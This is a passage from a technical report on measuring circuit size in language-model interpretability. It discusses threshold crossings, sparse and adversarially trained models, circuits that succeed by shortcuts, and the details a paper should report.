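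There are no published curves of loss against circuit size for the individual tasks, so we can't tell whether any of them has a dip. But dips are unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference, because they would have to inflate the size estimates of the dense circuits by an average factor of 16 without inflating those of the sparse ones. Even a dip like the running example's on all 20 tasks would account for a factor of only 5.8. The ratio also stayed at about 16 across a range of target losses, whereas a dip usually affects only some of them.

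The tuning procedure, which ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task, gives some further protection. If it favoured small circuits, it would have ranked a job that ended at a late crossing below one that didn't. Choosing the best of many jobs also favours jobs that passed by luck, but this applies to both kinds of model.

Errors shared across tasks are a more serious concern. Gradient-based mask training may work better on a sparse network, where fewer components interact. The dense model's circuits would then be further above their true minimum size on every task. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than an attribution ranking did, so the search method matters a lot, but this doesn't show that the masks come equally close to the minimum in both models.

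Part of the sixteenfold difference in circuit size may also follow directly from the sparsity, because pruning removes nodes but the reported size is the number of nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. If ten nodes each feed the same ten others, a dense model has 100 edges among them and a model with a tenth of those weights has 10, although both circuits contain the same 20 nodes. The edge count is still a reasonable measure, since fewer connections make a circuit easier to trace by hand. A later replication on three natural-language tasks counted nodes instead. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third.

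*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the unit used to measure circuit size. It studies a vision transformer whose smallest weights were set to zero after ordinary training. With 70% and 90% of the weights removed, the circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's. But the whole network had 3.3 and 10 times fewer, so the circuits made up no smaller a share of the remaining weights. They also had slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits. Part of that increase depended on the ablation method. When ablation used activations from other images instead of the mean, the node count for one of the 90%-sparse models no longer differed clearly from the dense model's.

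This result doesn't contradict the Python experiments, because removing weights from a finished model is different from training a model to work with few weights. But it suggests reporting the share of surviving weights alongside the edge count.

### Adversarial training and the faithfulness target

Elimadi published the measured values of F, so readers can check directly how a non-monotone curve affects the conclusions. The study tests whether a model with simpler internal representations also has smaller circuits. After further training on the same billion tokens, the standard and adversarially trained (robust) copies of GPT-2 small both correctly identified the indirect object more than 99% of the time. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into separate features, found 1,612 active features on this task in the standard model and 1,196 in the robust one.

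The circuit sizes are first crossings on a grid that roughly doubles at each step. A reported size of 1,000 therefore means that the circuit failed at 512 and passed at 1,000. The true first crossing could be anywhere between those sizes, assuming the grid didn't miss an earlier one. The last column gives the resulting range for the ratio.

| Target | Standard | Robust | Standard divided by robust |
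|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, first crossing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.51 to 2.0 |
| 90%, first crossing | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 to 7.8 |
| 95%, first crossing | 16,000 | 2,000 | 4.0 to 16 |
| 95%, stable crossing | 16,000 | 8,000 | 1.0 to 4.0 |

Given the tie at 85%, either circuit could be nearly twice the size of the other. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives 930 and 902 edges, so the sizes are probably close.

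The eightfold difference at 95% depends on which crossing one uses. The robust model's curve dips below 0.95 at 4,000 edges, so its stable crossing on this grid is 8,000 edges, which reduces the difference to twofold. The robust model still has the smaller circuit, but the grid is too coarse to rule out that the advantage is tiny.

At the 90% threshold, the first and stable crossings agree on the grid, so the problem is noise rather than non-monotonicity. The standard model's F rises only from 0.87 at 1,000 edges to 0.91 at 8,000. With 200 prompts, the number Elimadi used, Rai and colleagues' noise floor for this task implies a standard error of about 0.02, so the crossing could be almost anywhere between those two sizes.

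Elimadi also measured five other robust models, and every one reached 90% and 95% with fewer edges than the standard model. All these comparisons use the same standard model, so they are weaker replication than they would be with separate controls. If the standard model's F at 2,000 edges were 0.90 instead of 0.89, it would reach the 90% target at 2,000 edges, and three of the six robust models would only tie with it. A second pair of models, trained on different text, is better evidence because it has its own control. In that pair, the standard model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% and 8,000 to reach 95%, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000.

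One can avoid the crossings altogether by comparing F at the same circuit size:

| Edges | 128 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust | −0.09 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model scores clearly higher in small circuits, but the robust model scores 0.08 higher at 2,000 edges, a gap that noise would not easily explain. This supports Elimadi's conclusion that the answer depends on the faithfulness target. The size ratios are so large because the standard curve is nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, where a difference of a few hundredths in F changes the circuit size by thousands of edges.

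The circuits in the main results consist of the top k edges, some of which may be disconnected from the rest. In a separate check, Elimadi added only edges that kept the circuit connected, and the area under the curve for this task rose by 0.81. This is a large change, given that the standard model's original area was 0.87, so crossings measured on circuits built this way might give different ratios.

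Elimadi's second task, completing a year range, provides a clear example of a curve that passes, fails and passes again. The values for the standard model are:

| Edges | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| F ≥ 0.90? | fails | passes | fails | passes | passes | fails | passes |

With τ = 0.90, the first crossing is at most 256 edges and the stable crossing is above 4,000, more than 15 times as many. Bisection over the whole graph would test 16,245, 8,122 and 4,061 edges. Judging by the nearest measured sizes, the first two would pass and the third would fail, so the search would return more than 4,061 edges. If it were capped at 5% of the edges, as in Tigges and colleagues' search, it could not return more than 1,624. The failure at 512 is small enough to be noise, but the fall from 0.94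 to 0.87 is harder to dismiss. At τ = 0.85, every size from 128 up passes, so the problem disappears.

Elimadi doesn't use this task as evidence for the main claim, because the robust model is noticeably worse at it.

### When the smaller circuit is the worse explanation

So far, this report has counted missing a smaller passing circuit as an error. Some researchers would object that the smaller circuit may pass for the wrong reasons, in which case missing it does no harm.

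The replication of the weight-sparse experiments found several examples. In one, it pruned a model on a nonsense task in which "is" had to follow a male name and "when" had to follow a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, while the real pronoun task needed about 10 for similar accuracy. The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have built the circuit from parts that served other purposes.

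Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the model. In the full model, one attention head normally focuses on the name, but in one circuit it spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still succeeded because every node it kept in that head responded to names. In another test, the pruning data contained only sentences about two people of opposite gender. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model usually handled those sentences correctly.

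One cause is the normalisation layer, which rescales a network's activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the layer amplifies what remains, and a few weak contributions can determine the output. Fixing the scale at the full model's values made the circuits much larger at the same loss, but didn't consistently improve how they generalised.

The replication's ablation method may have encouraged these shortcuts. It replaced removed nodes with zero, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original work. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also reports that removing the circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damages performance, so the model does use them. However, this doesn't show that they do the same job in the circuit as in the model.

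A related objection is that there may be no single circuit to measure. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification when every other edge is set to zero. By penalising overlap with earlier results, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both produced the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. Over 20 runs, the circuits averaged 929 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

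Those 11 edges alone still gave more than 90% accuracy, and an exhaustive search among them found a three-edge circuit with 86.7%, running from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. A "minimal circuit" for this task can have three edges or around a thousand, depending on the criterion. Accuracy is more lenient because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one, whereas faithfulness requires keeping most of the original margin between them.

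The three-edge circuit probably doesn't work the way the model does. Its only head is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, which lower the scores of names in the text. The circuit keeps no edges that would direct the head's attention, so the head presumably attends to all positions about equally. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit succeeds by favoring the name that appears less often.

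The same experiments give direct evidence that the pass/fail test isn't monotone. When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 31.2% on a mixture of two sentence types, which differ in the order of the names, so it must have been 31.2% or lower on at least one type. Yet for each type separately, they found sparse circuits that perform well without any of the three edges. At least one of these circuits therefore works alone but fails when all the model's other edges except those three are added to it.

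Chen and colleagues explain the variety with a counting argument. If each edge adds a small contribution to the output, there are so many possible subsets of edges that many must have almost the same sum. They don't conclude that circuit discovery is useless, because the circuits they found do affect the behaviour. But each is one of many that work, so none should be called the mechanism.

Different circuits may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task, using rare tokens for some and common tokens for others. The circuits differed in their edges, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. But each circuit worked about as well on the other kind of token, and in every model above 70M parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and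 common tokens made no reliable difference. As a check, they trained small models that used two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

The circuits for rare tokens were larger but showed no sign of a different or more complex mechanism. Moving the pruning cutoff one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed how well the circuits transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points. A twofold difference in circuit size between two models is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ.

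Both studies also show that the result depends heavily on the test procedure. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC at the same cutoff with two kinds of ablation, and the circuits averaged 353 edges with corrupted-input ablation and 2,195 with zero ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every edge that leaves a selected component, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that passes under one procedure can therefore fail badly under the other.

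Researchers can respond to these problems without abandoning small circuits by making the test stricter and then looking for the smallest circuit that passes. They could, for example, restore random subsets of the components outside the circuit and require the circuit to keep working. This would reject circuits that succeed only because everything else is disabled, including those whose performance dips when more components are added. Searching for the worst subset would make the test stricter still, but it could reject sound circuits over minor noise.

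### What to report

A reader can judge a circuit size only if the paper gives enough detail to work out what the search could have missed. Elimadi's appendix lists F at every tested size, and without that list readers could not have seen the dip at 4,000 edges. The table shows the minimum a paper should report, using the 1,024-component example with invented details where necessary.

| Item | What to state | Example |
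|---|---|---|
| Quantity | which size, and in what unit | first and stable crossings, in components |
| Ranking | scoring method, signed or absolute order, and how the circuit is built | EAP-IG, absolute order, top k |
| Ablation | the substitute value, and whether it applies to nodes or edges | corrupted input, edges |
| τ | the threshold, and whether overshoot counts as failure | 0.85, overshoot allowed |
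| Full curve | F at every tested size, up to the full model | passes at 128, 256 and 1,024; fails at 512 and at 64 or below |
| Prompts | number, standard error of F, and whether the search used them | 1,000 held-out prompts, standard error 0.006 |
| Range | where the search started, and whether each end passed | 64 (fails) to 128 (passes) for the first crossing |
| Bracket | both ends, with the evidence for each | first crossing 118 to 120; stable crossing about 701; smallest passing circuit 3 to 120 |

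When a paper compares two models, the first four items and the prompts should match, but the search ranges can differ. The paper should report the ratio along with the range that the two brackets allow and the difference in F at a few fixed sizes. If the method involves random choices, such as a mask's starting values, the paper should also report the spread of sizes over several runs.
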